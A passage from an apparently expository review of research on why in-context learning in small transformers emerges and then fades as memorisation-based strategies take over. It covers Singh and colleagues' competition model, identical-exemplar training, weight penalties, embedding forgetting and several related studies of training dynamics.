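ICL remains almost intact when μ₁ is below a sharp threshold of about 0.076 and disappears when μ₁ is above it. The published value of 0.1 is only about a third higher than the threshold. At this value, the growth of *d* slows to roughly a tenth of its initial speed around *d* = 0.55, which prolongs the period of coexistence.

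Competition eventually removes ICL, but earlier it holds CIWL back. With α = 0.01, the threshold falls to about 0.019, so a much smaller advantage for CIWL is enough to make ICL fade.

### A way around the competition

The competition term has a loophole, because it depends on the sizes of *a* and *d*, while the errors depend only on the products *abc* and *dbc*. Multiply *b* by some number *k*, and divide *a* and *d* by *k*. Both products stay the same:

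$$\frac{a}{k}\,(kb)\,c = abc, \qquad \frac{d}{k}\,(kb)\,c = dbc .$$

But the competition term shrinks by a factor of *k*⁴:

$$\alpha\left(\frac{a}{k}\right)^2\left(\frac{d}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{\alpha\, a^2 d^2}{k^4} .$$

With *k* = 3, it is 81 times smaller. If both strategies are perfect and α = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.1 to about 0.0012, and a larger *k* brings it as close to zero as we like. The same applies to the full vectors. So the loss function doesn't require the model to give up one strategy, because the model can keep both and still have a loss near zero by making the shared components large and the rival ones small.

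Gradient descent does move in this direction. If the steps are very small, the equations above imply that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(b^2 - a^2 - d^2\big) = 8\alpha\, a^2 d^2 ,$$

and the same holds with *c* in place of *b*. Whenever both strategies are present, the shared components therefore grow relative to the rival ones.

With μ₁ = 0.01, *d* no longer stays stuck if *b* and *c* are free to change. The shared components slowly grow, the competition weakens, and *d* eventually starts to increase again. Once CIWL is perfect, nothing increases *a*, and the remaining competition still shrinks it, although more slowly. A small preference then delays the fading of ICL instead of preventing it, though ICL could still look permanent in a simulation that stops too early.

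A penalty on large weights would limit the growth of *b* and *c*, which might make ICL last longer. In the 2023 experiments, such penalties slowed or stopped the fading of ICL in some settings. The agreement with the model may be a coincidence, since a weight penalty also affects *a* and *d* directly and the published model doesn't include one.

### The published simulation

Singh and colleagues simulated the full model with the vector sizes above, μ₁ = α = 0.1, and a learning rate of 1. They drew each initial value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

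After a plateau, the ICL error drops quickly, and the model has almost fully learned ICL by about 5,000 steps. The CIWL error falls more slowly. As **d** approaches its target, **a** returns to zero and the ICL error rises again. These curves have the same general shape as the real network's losses on the ICL and CIWL tests.

Singh and colleagues repeated the simulation with 12 random seeds. The timing and size of the changes varied, but the general pattern mostly stayed the same. With some seeds, the vectors never left the initial plateau during the simulation. They think the saddle point is the likely cause.

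The 2024 proof suggests one way this could happen. Near zero, moving all three vectors towards their targets lowers the loss, but reversing the sign of one of them makes the loss rise. If the random starting vectors have the wrong combination of signs, gradient descent may at first push them back towards zero. They would then have to get very close to the saddle point before leaving it in a useful direction.

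### A brief setback for CIWL

In the simulation, the CIWL error also rises slightly and briefly when ICL is nearly fully learned, then resumes its fall. Singh and colleagues hadn't deliberately built this effect into the simulation. When they went back to their transformer's loss curves, they found a similar rise on the CIWL test.

The setback is better evidence for the model than the overall rise and fall of ICL, because the model's ingredients were chosen to produce that rise and fall. The setback appeared in the model first and was found in the network afterwards. Still, only the shapes of the two curves match, and other models might produce the same shape.

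Singh and colleagues say they don't fully understand the setback. They guess that CIWL is slowly developing in parallel, and that the competition briefly pushes it back as ICL forms. The gradient for *d* allows this, because the pull on *d* weakens as the ICL error falls, while the competition grows with *a*².

In the simplified version, though, the competition lowers *d* only under certain conditions. With *a* = *b* = *c* = 1 and μ₁ = α = 0.1, *d* must already be above 0.5, and a slowly learned *d* probably has not reached that value when ICL forms.

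Changes in the shared components may be part of the cause. The CIWL error depends on **b** and **c** as well as **d**, and both change quickly while ICL forms. If **d** still points partly in the wrong direction then, larger values of **b** and **c** magnify the resulting error, so the CIWL error could rise even if **d** itself isn't getting worse. Tracking the direction and length of **d** through the simulation would show which explanation is right.

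### Removing the preference

Singh and colleagues also ran 12 seeds with μ₁ = 0 and the other settings unchanged. ICL emerged first and stayed. The competition pushed **d** towards zero, so the CIWL error rose.

This makes sense because, with μ₁ = 0, either strategy can bring the loss to zero. Once one does, there is no loss left to drive learning of the other, and ICL is learned faster. The researchers concluded that a strategy will last if it is learned faster than the other and works equally well in the long run, so they looked for training data on which ICL has no long-run disadvantage.

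An exact tie may not be necessary in practice. In the simplified version, a small disadvantage either leaves ICL in place or makes it fade much more slowly, depending on whether *b* and *c* can change. Singh and colleagues report simulations for only two values of μ₁, so they don't show how the full model behaves between those values.

### What the model assumes

The simulations show that the features built into the loss function are enough to produce transience, but they can't establish that the same features cause it in the transformer, because the researchers added the competition and the long-run preference by hand. They also chose μ₁, α and the vector sizes without measuring corresponding quantities in the transformer.

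The preference is the least explained part of the model, which represents it as a fixed amount of error, μ₁, that ICL can never remove. In a real network, ICL's disadvantage must have a cause, such as the difficulty of matching two different drawings of the same character, and the disadvantage could change during training.

The competition also differs from the one in Layer 1, where the strategies share a fixed total of attention. In the model, **a** and **d** can both be large, but the loss penalizes this. Singh and colleagues note that one can also read α as a fixed version of a Lagrange multiplier, a mathematical device for enforcing a constraint. The constraint here is that either **a** or **d** must be zero, which is stricter than the one in the network, where a single head can divide its attention between the two roles.

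The model is also less convincing about cooperation than about competition. The network can start learning CIWL without a previous-token head, but the model treats CIWL as a product of three vectors, just like ICL, so CIWL has its own plateau. CIWL's separate vector **d** is also larger and slower to learn than **a**.

One could test the cooperation by training the model on the ICL error alone, without the CIWL error. This would correspond to the experiment with ICL-only data, where the real network got stuck for a long time. If **a**, **b** and **c** took much longer to learn without **d**, the model would reproduce the most surprising finding in the paper. The published simulations don't include this test.

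The model does agree with some of the other experiments. If **b** and **c** are fixed at their targets, the model learns **a** without a plateau, much as ICL formed quickly when the transformer started with a trained Layer 2. If CIWL is already perfect, ICL doesn't form.

The model does not match the experiment that took Layer 2 from different stages of a CIWL-only run. In the model, both strategies have the same targets for **b** and **c**, so the shared components should become more useful for ICL as CIWL is learned. In the network, weights from late in the run no longer helped ICL. To represent this, the model would need slightly different targets for the two strategies, so that the shared components could become too specialised.

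It is also unclear how blocking ICL would affect the model. In the simplified equations, a perfect ICL mechanism reduces the pull on *d* from a factor of 1.1 to 0.1 when μ₁ = 0.1, so blocking ICL should speed up CIWL. But ICL also helps *b* and *c*, and losing that help should slow CIWL down. The real network learned CIWL about as quickly when it couldn't attend to the previous token. The two effects might cancel out in the model as well, but Singh and colleagues don't report a simulation of this.

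The model represents the training data only indirectly. Fewer classes might correspond to a smaller **d**, which would make CIWL faster and leave less time for ICL. The direction of this effect matches the experiments, but the model has no rule for converting a number of classes into a vector size, so it can't predict how many classes a network needs before ICL appears.

### Deriving the dynamics instead

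*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* shows how a small model can be derived from the network and its data. It covers tasks whose rule stays the same when the tokens in a sequence are consistently renamed. The researchers prove that if an attention-only transformer trained on such a task starts with weights in a certain set of simple combinations, gradient descent keeps them in that set.

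A few numbers can then describe the whole network. Each measures the strength of a basic operation in a particular component, such as attending to the previous position or matching a token with an identical one. These numbers resemble **a**, **b**, **c** and **d**, but their equations follow from the architecture and the training data.

The proof applies only to weights that start inside the set. The researchers don't prove that weights starting elsewhere move towards it, although their experiments suggest that they do.

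The researchers' formula for how memory weakens the ICL gradient partly supports the form of Singh and colleagues' 2025 loss function, in which the CIWL error similarly multiplies the gradient for **a**. But the formula applies to a memory that shares nothing with the induction circuit, so it is not evidence for the shared vectors **b** and **c** or for the competition between **a** and **d**. A similar derivation for CIWL could show whether α and μ₁ correspond to anything measurable in a transformer.

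## Training data and other changes that make in-context learning last

The simulations with μ₁ = 0 suggest that ICL should last in a transformer if it works as well as CIWL on the training data in the long run. Singh and colleagues tested this with data on which either strategy can still solve the task.

### Why ICL is at a disadvantage

CIWL matches the query to a label that is always the same, while ICL matches it to a drawing in the context, which varies. With 20 drawings per class, there are 400 possible combinations of query and context drawing for ICL to match in each class, but only 20 combinations of query and label for CIWL.

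A few difficult combinations can account for most of the loss, because cross-entropy is very high for confident errors. Suppose ICL gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 49 sequences out of 50, and 0.1 on the 50th, where two people drew the same letter very differently. That one sequence accounts for over 80% of the total loss. CIWL never compares the two drawings, so it can avoid this kind of error.

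In 2023, Singh and colleagues instead blamed the softness of attention. Softness alone can't explain why CIWL wins, since CIWL also uses attention to find a label in the context.

### Making the exemplars identical

Singh and colleagues changed the bursty data so that the matching exemplar in the context is the same drawing as the query. In the table, X₁ and X₂ are two drawings of the letter X.

| Training data | Example | ICL has to match | CIWL has to match |
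|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bursty | X₁ 24 Y₁ 25 X₂ | X₂ with X₁ | X₂ with 24 |
| Identical exemplars | X₂ 24 Y₁ 25 X₂ | X₂ with X₂ | X₂ with 24 |

Training still uses all 20 drawings of each class, so CIWL requires as much memorisation as before. ICL no longer requires recognising two drawings as the same letter. If all the vectors have the same length, a vector's dot product with itself is larger than with any other vector, so a head that simply compares the drawings will score the right one highest.

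In the two-layer network, ICL emerged and stayed. The Flip score rose to 1, whereas on ordinary bursty data it eventually falls to 0.

Singh and colleagues then tried the same change in the 12-layer design from 2023, which includes MLPs. Of the eight context exemplars, the three from the query's class were copies of the query. The Flip score again approached 1, with no sign of a later decline.

The larger experiment is weaker evidence that ICL is permanent, because ICL fades much more slowly in the 12-layer network and the comparison run on ordinary data had lost only part of it by the end. The experiment can show that identical exemplars prevent the decline seen in the comparison run, but it can't rule out a decline later in training. Chan and colleagues' runs with the burstiest data similarly ended before ICL began to fade. The two-layer result is more convincing because its comparison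 run completed the switch to CIWL.

The change probably also makes ICL faster to learn, so it doesn't isolate the long-run disadvantage that μ₁ represents. To measure that disadvantage, researchers could train one network that can use only ICL and another that can use only CIWL, then compare their final losses on each kind of data.

The result is better evidence that the strategies race each other than that they cooperate. If each strategy in the mathematical model had its own **b** and **c**, the faster one could still win when μ₁ = 0, so the successful prediction doesn't depend on shared components.

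### Learning from context or copying an identical item

A network trained on identical exemplars might learn only to find an exact copy of the query and output the label beside it. This would be ICL by the definition used here, but a narrow form of it. Singh and colleagues report the Flip score for these networks but do not say whether the test exemplars also matched the query exactly. If they did, a network could score perfectly without being able to recognise different drawings of the same letter.

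The most direct check is to train on identical exemplars and test ICL throughout training with different drawings of the same character, as in X₁ 0 Y₁ 1 X₂. If accuracy stayed high, the more general ability to match different drawings would have lasted too. The same test with unfamiliar characters would show whether this ability extends to new classes. The two-layer network has an advantage on these tests because its pretrained image encoder may already give similar vectors to different drawings of a character.

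A stricter test would make the two forms of ICL produce different outputs. The context could contain an exact copy of the query labelled 1 and three other drawings of X labelled 0. A network that copies the label of an identical item would output 1, while one that gives equal weight to all the drawings of X would output 0.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, used a similar conflict to test whether 17 language models copy a nearby example or combine information across the prompt. About a third preferred the copied answer, and most of the others preferred the answer that followed the rule in the prompt. High accuracy on ordinary prompts wouldn't be enough to tell which of the two a model does.

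There is some evidence that training on exact copies can teach a network more than copying. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) reports strong and stable ICL when the training contexts contained exact copies. The researchers tested the network on classes absent from training, with four examples from each of two classes, and found a previous-token head and strong attention between similar items. Queries in such tests usually aren't copies of the examples. If that was true here, the network had learned to match items that were merely similar.

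They argue that exact copies help because matching them is trivial, so the previous-token head can form before the network learns a good measure of similarity. In the experiments with ordinary drawings, CIWL seems to help ICL by supplying matching and copying, but ICL may need much less help when matching is trivial. Training a new network on ICL-only data with identical exemplars would test this. If the network learned quickly, ICL wouldn't need CIWL on such data.

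### Repetition and similarity in other training data

Repeating useful items, which is different from making them identical to the query, mainly affects how quickly a network learns to attend to them. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) analyses a regression task in which the relevant token appears *B* times in the context. At the start of training, attention gives these copies *B* times as much total weight as it would give one. The network therefore learns faster, and it keeps this advantage on test data without repeats. The analysis does not cover whether the ability lasts.

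A context full of similar examples may encourage copying. *Contrast Matters* (2026) compares fine-tuning on random, similar and contrastive contexts, and measures ICL, IWL and label copying separately. With random contexts, ICL declined steadily during training. Copying declined with both random and contrastive contexts as ICL or IWL replaced it. Networks trained on similar contexts did worse when the test examples were unrelated to the query, perhaps because those examples interfered with their predictions. This is a reason to use less relevant contexts when testing networks trained on identical exemplars.

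*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) finds that training a language model on a copying task improves retrieval but makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text if the task replaces normal training. The researchers instead repeated passages averaging 64 tokens within otherwise ordinary text. With 10% sentence repetition, the share of tokens that a model could predict by recalling something earlier in the text rose to 2.86%. This adds exact matches to language data more realistically than putting one in every context, but the experiments concern retrieval rather than competition with a memory-based strategy.

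### Penalising large weights

In 2023, Singh and colleagues made ICL last by changing the loss instead of the data. L2 regularization adds the squares of the weights *w* to the loss, multiplied by a chosen coefficient λ:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2 .$$

As the penalty strength λ increased, ICL declined more slowly, and at some values it didn't decline at all during the run. The small amount of IWL that developed sometimes faded instead. With λ above 0.0001, however, ICL became transient again and IWL never developed, presumably because the penalty was so strong that it interfered with learning in general.

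Singh and colleagues concluded that ICL needs smaller weights overall than the strategy that replaces it. This seems plausible, since only the memory-based strategy has to store something about every class. Penalising large weights therefore adds to the long-run loss of the memory-based strategy, while using identical exemplars removes a source of loss for ICL. Both methods change which strategy has the lower loss in the end.

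The penalty's effect also depends on which weights it applies to. ICL still faded when Singh and colleagues penalised only the attention layers, but penalising only the MLPs or only the image encoder reduced the fading. They took this as evidence that the MLPs store the memorised information and that ICL fades because it competes with them.

That can't be the whole explanation for the two-layer network, which has no MLPs and a fixed image encoder but still switches to CIWL. Its label vectors and attention heads must hold most of its memory, so penalizing attention might have a different effect. The 2025 paper doesn't repeat the experiment in that network. The regularization results are therefore evidence about the balance between the strategies but not about whether the strategies share parts.

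### Resetting the embeddings

Another approach is to make the network forget some of what it has memorised. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) studied a stricter ability they call *structural ICL*, which means solving a task from context even when some tokens have random vectors the network has never encountered.

They found that this ability is also transient. In versions of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, they tested sentences such as "The dog is happy" with random vectors in place of the noun and adjective. Early in training, a simple classifier that read the model's internal vectors could tell the noun from the adjective, but its accuracy had fallen to chance by the end. Ordinary ICL, with familiar tokens, declined much more slowly.

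To preserve structural ICL, Anand and colleagues used three forms of forgetting:

- **Active forgetting** replaces all the token vectors with new random ones at regular intervals, every 1,000 steps in their main experiments. Small networks became almost perfect on unseen tokens, but they could no longer keep memorised information in their token vectors.
- **Temporary forgetting** does the same for the first part of training and then stops. On skewed data, networks learned to use memory for common tokens and context for rare or new ones.
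- **Probabilistic temporary forgetting** works during fine-tuning. Anand and colleagues replaced about 10% of the tokens in each batch with random vectors and restored the original token vectors after each update. After 2,000 steps, GPT-2 was much better at simple logical arguments that contained an unseen token.

L2 regularization didn't preserve structural ICL in the small networks, so a network that keeps ICL on familiar tokens may still fail to use it on new ones. Success on random vectors doesn't rule out exact copying, because a network can match two copies of a random vector without being able to match two different drawings of a letter.

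Forgetting keeps ICL useful by repeatedly erasing the memorised information that the model could use instead. That fits a race between strategies, but Anand and colleagues didn't test for shared components. In the coopetition network, resetting the label vectors would hold back CIWL but could also remove some of the early help that CIWL gives ICL.

### Encoding the context and the query separately

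Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, attribute the conflict to transformers encoding the context and the query in the same vectors. They examined the final vectors of query drawings in networks trained on different data, few of which were good at both ICL and IWL. Networks good at IWL grouped the drawings by class, while those good at ICL separated drawings of the same class by whether the context labelled them 0 or 1.

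This correlation is weak evidence about the cause. The network computes its answer from the final vector, so any network that can tell whether the answer is 0 or 1 has to represent that difference in the vector. Chen and colleagues also prove that the answer from standard attention can't in general be written as the dot product of one vector for the context and one for the query. The proof shows that attention mixes the context and query, but not that this mixing makes ICL fade.

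They designed an architecture called CoQE to keep the two separate. A *sample encoder* processes each drawing without access to the context, and a *task encoder* processes the context. For classification, the network stores a fixed vector for every class. When a class appears in the context, the task encoder temporarily replaces its fixed vector with a new one. The score for a class is the dot product of its vector with the query's vector.

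With this separation alone, ICL appeared early and then faded almost completely as the task encoder's vectors converged towards the fixed ones. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the scores during training, increasing it every 10,000 steps. The table shows final accuracy for different starting values of the noise's mean. Chance accuracy for ICL is 50%.

| Starting mean of the noise | ICL accuracy | IWL accuracy |
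|---|---|---|
| No noise | 55.1% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 81.9% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 89.3% |
| 7 | 88.2% | 77.7% |
| 9 | 86.0% | 72.6% |

The result without noise is hard to reconcile with the claim that a shared representation space is the main cause of the conflict. Noise alone doesn't solve the problem either, because an ordinary transformer trained with noise did slightly worse on average than one trained without it. CoQE seems to need both noise and separate representation spaces.

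Across five kinds of training data, a CoQE network with about a million weights averaged 88.7% on in-context learning (ICL) and 79.2% on in-weights learning (IWL), compared with 64.4% and 47.3% for a transformer of similar size. Transformers with L2 regularization or forgetting did no better on ICL than the ordinary transformer.

These runs are too short to test persistence fairly. They lasted 100,000 steps of 24 sequences, or 2.4 million sequences in total, while the longest runs in 2023 used 1.6 billion. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that regularization may take around 10 million steps to have an effect. CoQE also requires a clear division between context and query, which many language tasks lack.

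The IWL test leaves the query's class out of the context, so the experiments don't measure CIWL and can't show whether CoQE prevents the kind of competition found in Layer 1 of the coopetition network. CoQE may retain some cooperation, since both strategies use the same sample encoder. Learning the fixed class vectors trains that encoder to group drawings by class, which should also make it easier to match a query with the context. One could test this by training CoQE without the part of the loss that uses only the fixed vectors. If ICL then formed more slowly, that would mean IWL helps ICL even in a network designed to separate them.

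## How far the finding extends

The evidence that ICL and CIWL share a circuit comes from a network with two attention layers, no MLPs and learned position vectors. Singh and colleagues also varied these features and tracked the accuracy of each strategy, but they report no checkpoint swaps or clamped training runs for the altered networks. The accuracy results therefore show in which altered networks ICL appears and fades, but not whether it shares components with CIWL in those networks.

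### Positions, MLPs and depth

Singh and colleagues tried two common alternatives to learned position vectors. *Sinusoidal* encoding adds a fixed pattern of waves to each token's vector. *Rotary* encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so their dot product varies with the distance between tokens. ICL didn't emerge with either one in the two-layer network. Singh and colleagues suspect that both make it harder for Layer 1 to learn to attend to the previous token. The 12-layer networks of 2023 developed ICL with sinusoidal encoding, so larger networks don't have this restriction.

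The two-layer networks of 2024 used rotary encoding and learned ICL from reshuffled labels, so rotary encoding doesn't stop a small network from forming an induction circuit. But those networks had only 50 classes and no other strategy available. On bursty data, ICL has to form before CIWL is complete, so a previous-token head that develops slowly may come too late. Giving a rotary network a previous-token attention pattern from the start would test this. If CIWL developed as usual in the sinusoidal and rotary networks, it didn't help enough to get ICL started.

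Adding MLPs made little difference in the main setting of 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each. But with five drawings per class, ICL appeared, faded and then returned, which it didn't do on the same data without MLPs. Singh and colleagues say this makes it hard to claim that any strategy is final in small networks with MLPs, so they restricted their main analysis to attention-only networks. If ICL can return after fading, a run that stops while CIWL is dominant may have stopped too early. The mathematical model can't produce such a return, because nothing in it rebuilds ICL once CIWL is perfect.

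The attention-only result is more secure, since CIWL remained dominant when Singh and colleagues extended the main run to 16 times its original length. But most transformers in practical use have MLPs, which led to much more pure IWL in experiments with few classes and few drawings per class. The MLPs may let the network store labels outside the attention heads, which would make the memory-based strategy less likely to share those heads with ICL.

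For the 12-layer design, the 2025 paper reports only which strategy determines the answer, including in the run with identical exemplars. A deeper network could plausibly also reuse its induction heads for CIWL, but more layers allow many other ways to combine stored knowledge with the context.

### Fading with independent circuits

ICL can also fade in networks where the two strategies appear to share nothing. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a network with one attention layer followed by an MLP. Each item is a random vector labeled +1 or −1. The context contains 100 labeled items, and the query is an exact copy of one of them.

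Each item and its label form a single token here, so the network doesn't need a previous-token head. One attention head can find the copy of the query and read its label, while the MLP can memorise the label from the query alone. Nguyen and Reddy assume that the two work independently and that the network adds their scores:

$$z = z_{\text{MLP}}(x) + w \sum_{j} \frac{e^{\beta\, x_j \cdot x}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\, x_k \cdot x}}\, \ell_j .$$

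Here *x* is the query, and $x_j$ and $\ell_j$ are the items and labels in the context. The number β controls how sharply the head attends to matching items, and *w* controls how strongly it copies their labels. While both are small, gradient descent changes them at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\big(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\big), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta},$$

where *N* is the number of items in the context and $c_2$ is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on the MLP. The important quantity is $c_1$, the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label. It is about 0.5 for an untrained MLP. If the MLP learns to give the right label a probability of 0.99, $c_1$ falls to 0.01 and ICL develops about 50 times more slowly.

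Memorisation competes with in-context learning (ICL) simply by leaving less loss for ICL to reduce. More items take longer to memorise, which gives ICL more time to develop. Networks trained on far fewer than about 10,000 items memorised them and never learned ICL, while networks trained on far more did learn it. Near 10,000 items, runs with different random seeds ended up with one or the other, but rarely both.

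In this model and in the formula from *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, memory can only slow ICL down. However, Singh and colleagues' network got stuck on data that only ICL could solve.

The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. CIWL has no advantage over pure IWL in Nguyen and Reddy's task, since there are only two labels and a context of 100 items almost always contains both. (For the same reason, their test for IWL would not distinguish it from CIWL.) Matching is also trivial when the query is an exact copy, so ICL needs little help. Nguyen and Reddy assume that the two circuits are independent. This assumption gives successful predictions, and it may well be true of their network without being true of the coopetition network.

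The cause of the fading also differs. Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer transformer lost ICL only when they penalised large weights more heavily in the attention head than in the MLP. Once the MLP has memorised the labels, the attention head can reduce the loss very little, so the penalty shrinks its weights. Nothing else in the equations would remove ICL.

This agrees with two of Singh and colleagues' results. In 2023, penalising only the MLPs reduced the fading, and in 2025, ICL lasted when the context contained an exact copy of the query. But ICL also fades in their ordinary two-layer runs, for which they report no weight penalty, so the fading there needs another explanation, such as competition for attention in Layer 1 combined with ICL's long-run disadvantage.

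### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the order of the strategies without referring to circuits. They compare transformers with two ideal predictors. The *generalising predictor* works for any task of the kind the network is learning, while the *memorising predictor* assumes the current task was in the training data.

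The simplest of the three settings uses urns that hold different proportions of several types of ball. Each sequence is a series of draws from one urn, and the network predicts the next ball. The generalising predictor estimates the proportions from the balls drawn so far. The memorising predictor infers which of the training urns the balls probably came from and uses that urn's known proportions. Transformers trained on a moderate number of urns first behaved like the generalising predictor and later like the memorising one.

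Counting the balls is enough for this task, so an induction head isn't needed. Wurgaft and colleagues didn't use the networks' weights to make their predictions, so the fit doesn't show which circuits the networks had. They also use "in-context learning" for any use of the context, which covers both predictors, but only the ability to handle new urns fades.

Their explanation is that networks prefer simple strategies at first and accurate ones later. They model the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, in which the memorising predictor has the weight

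$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = \gamma\, N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - \Delta C .$$

*N* is now the number of training steps, Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and Δ*C* is how much more complex that predictor is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The memorising predictor has to include every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. The constants α and γ describe how quickly evidence accumulates during training, and a third constant is part of Δ*C*.

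Early in training, Δ*C* is the larger term and the generalising predictor dominates. The balance changes when η reaches zero, at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\, \Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

If α were 0.5, halving the advantage of memorisation would make generalisation last four times as long. As that advantage approaches zero, the time before generalisation fades can grow without limit. This agrees with the simulations in which ICL lasted after Singh and colleagues removed its long-run disadvantage.

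The formula predicts the transformers' outputs very well with only three fitted constants for 11 training runs. Across 72 combinations of settings, the average R² was 0.97 for a regression task, and the average agreement was 0.92 for a version of Nguyen and Reddy's classification task. Networks with wider MLPs also memorised more readily, which corresponds to a smaller penalty for complexity in the formula.

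The formula is compatible with coopetition. It describes which strategy dominates once both are reasonable candidates, and it applies only after a minimum amount of training, so it doesn't cover the initial plateau, where CIWL appears to help ICL. A simple strategy can still be hard for gradient descent to find if it needs several components at once. The coopetition experiments also suggest that "simple strategies come first" is incomplete, since the same ICL strategy formed quickly on one kind of data and very slowly on another.

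Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the settings they studied have only two main predictors. They also caution that the length of a compressed program may be a poor measure of how hard a strategy is for a transformer to implement. CIWL illustrates this problem, because components that already exist for one strategy may make another easier to add.

### Fading without learned features

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found the same sequence of generalisation and memorisation in kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new input by combining the answers to training inputs according to a measure of similarity. Because this measure is fixed, the system can't form circuits such as induction heads.

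Their task is *in-context linear regression*. Each context contains inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$ related by a hidden linear rule, with some noise, and the system predicts the output for one more input. The system trains on a limited set of rules and is tested on whether it can also handle new ones.

A rough solution for any rule multiplies each input by its output, adds up the results and compares the sum with the final input:

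$$\hat{y} \;\propto\; x_{\text{final}} \cdot \sum_i y_i\, x_i .$$

Each term is a product of three quantities from the context, so this is a degree-three polynomial. Recognising which training rule produced the context requires higher-degree terms. Kernel regression of this type needs fewer examples to learn low-degree terms. As the data grows, it therefore first learns the average training rule, then an approximate solution for all rules, and finally the details of the training rules. The error on new rules falls and then rises again.

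Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalisation here is an unfinished form of memorisation. They contrast this with explanations based on competing circuits, including that of Singh and colleagues. Their theory matched the experiments up to 50,000 training examples, but the predicted curves extend to a trillion. They also report substantially delaying memorisation in transformers by removing higher-order statistical patterns from the set of training rules while keeping the number of rules the same.

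These results show that a general ability can appear and fade without circuits, but a transformer may still lose ICL because of its circuits. Turnbull and Simon's explanation resembles the "on the way" condition in the coopetition paper, since both place the temporary strategy on the route to the permanent one.

The resemblance is limited, because in kernel regression the general solution is part of the memorising solution, and the system can't complete the memorising solution without it. The coopetition network learned CIWL about as quickly when Singh and colleagues prevented ICL, and a one-layer network learned CIWL without ever having ICL, so ICL isn't just an incomplete version of CIWL.

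### Sharing Layer 1 instead of Layer 2

The components that two strategies share can depend on the task. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuits of two-layer transformers with MLPs. The training sequences come from a fixed set of *K* Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and its own table of transition probabilities.

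The best general strategy, which an induction circuit carries out, is to find earlier occurrences of the current state and check what followed them. The best memory-based strategy is to recognise the chain and use its stored transition table. To do so, the network encodes each pair of neighbouring states, averages these codes over the sequence, and uses the average to retrieve the chain's transition probabilities. Gibson and colleagues call this average a *task vector*. When they inserted one chain's task vector while the network was processing a sequence from another chain, the network's predictions followed the first chain.

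The table compares these circuits with those of the coopetition network.

| Task | Strategy | Layer 1 attention | Layer 2 attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and labels | ICL | Previous token | Finds a match and copies the label |
| Images and labels | CIWL | The label itself | Finds a match and copies the label |
| Markov chains | General | Previous state | Finds matches and copies what followed |
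| Markov chains | Memory-based | Previous state | Averages over the sequence |

In the Markov networks, Layer 1 attends to the previous state under both strategies, but the strategies differ in Layer 2 and the MLPs. Strategies therefore share components outside the image-label task too, but they don't always compete in Layer 1 and cooperate in Layer 2.

Sharing a component also doesn't guarantee that one strategy helps the other to form. When the number of chains, *K*, was large enough for the induction circuit to appear, its formation time didn't depend on *K*. Memorising more chains takes longer, so the formation time should change with *K* if the memory-based strategy were speeding up the induction circuit. Gibson and colleagues trained a simplified transformer on an effectively unlimited supply of chains, which left it nothing to memorise, and it still formed an induction circuit.

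The researchers also found two weak correlations in their data that help early in training. In their chains, the next state is slightly more likely than usual to be the same as the previous one, so attending to the previous state brings a small benefit even before Layer 2 can use the information properly. The second correlation gives matching an early benefit. When they removed the first correlation from the simplified transformer's data, attention to the previous state initially grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, as their theory predicted.

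Nguyen and Reddy describe a similar effect. If a context contains more +1 labels than −1 labels, a query chosen at random from it is more likely to have the label +1. This small correlation pushes the attention head towards copying labels. When every context contains equal numbers of the two labels, the correlation disappears, and their equations no longer guarantee that the network will learn ICL.

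Singh and colleagues' contexts always contain one example of each of two labels, so counting labels gives no hint about the answer. CIWL may help their network so much partly because the data provides no easier way to leave the plateau. One could test this by adding a third exemplar-label pair to each context in the ICL-only data, so that one label appears twice, and choosing the query at random from the classes in the context. If the network then learned ICL quickly, CIWL would be only one of several possible sources of early help.

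For the later change of strategy, Gibson and colleagues find two thresholds:

- Below about 94 chains, the network memorises before an induction circuit can form.
- Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, the induction circuit forms first and the memory-based strategy eventually replaces it.
- Above about 7,000 chains, they expect the general strategy to last indefinitely, because the network can't store and retrieve so many transition tables.

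Two interventions support the idea that speed determines the lower threshold. Slowing the growth of previous-state attention roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the network the chain's identity directly, which speeds up memorisation, raised it about tenfold. However, the second intervention wouldn't reveal any cooperation between the two strategies, because it gives the network less need to build the components they might share.

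The upper threshold is less certain because training loss keeps falling slowly in runs with many chains. The figure of 7,000 is based on how the period of generalisation lengthens as *K* increases, and another method gives about 5,000. Neither number applies directly to the coopetition network, which still switches to CIWL with 12,800 classes. Storing a label for each class requires much less information than storing a table of transition probabilities for each chain.

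### Memory in the MLPs

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) found that a network can retain some of its general ability after that ability seems to have faded. They trained transformers with three blocks, each containing attention and an MLP, on in-context linear regression. The networks first got better at new rules, then got worse at them as they memorised the training rules.

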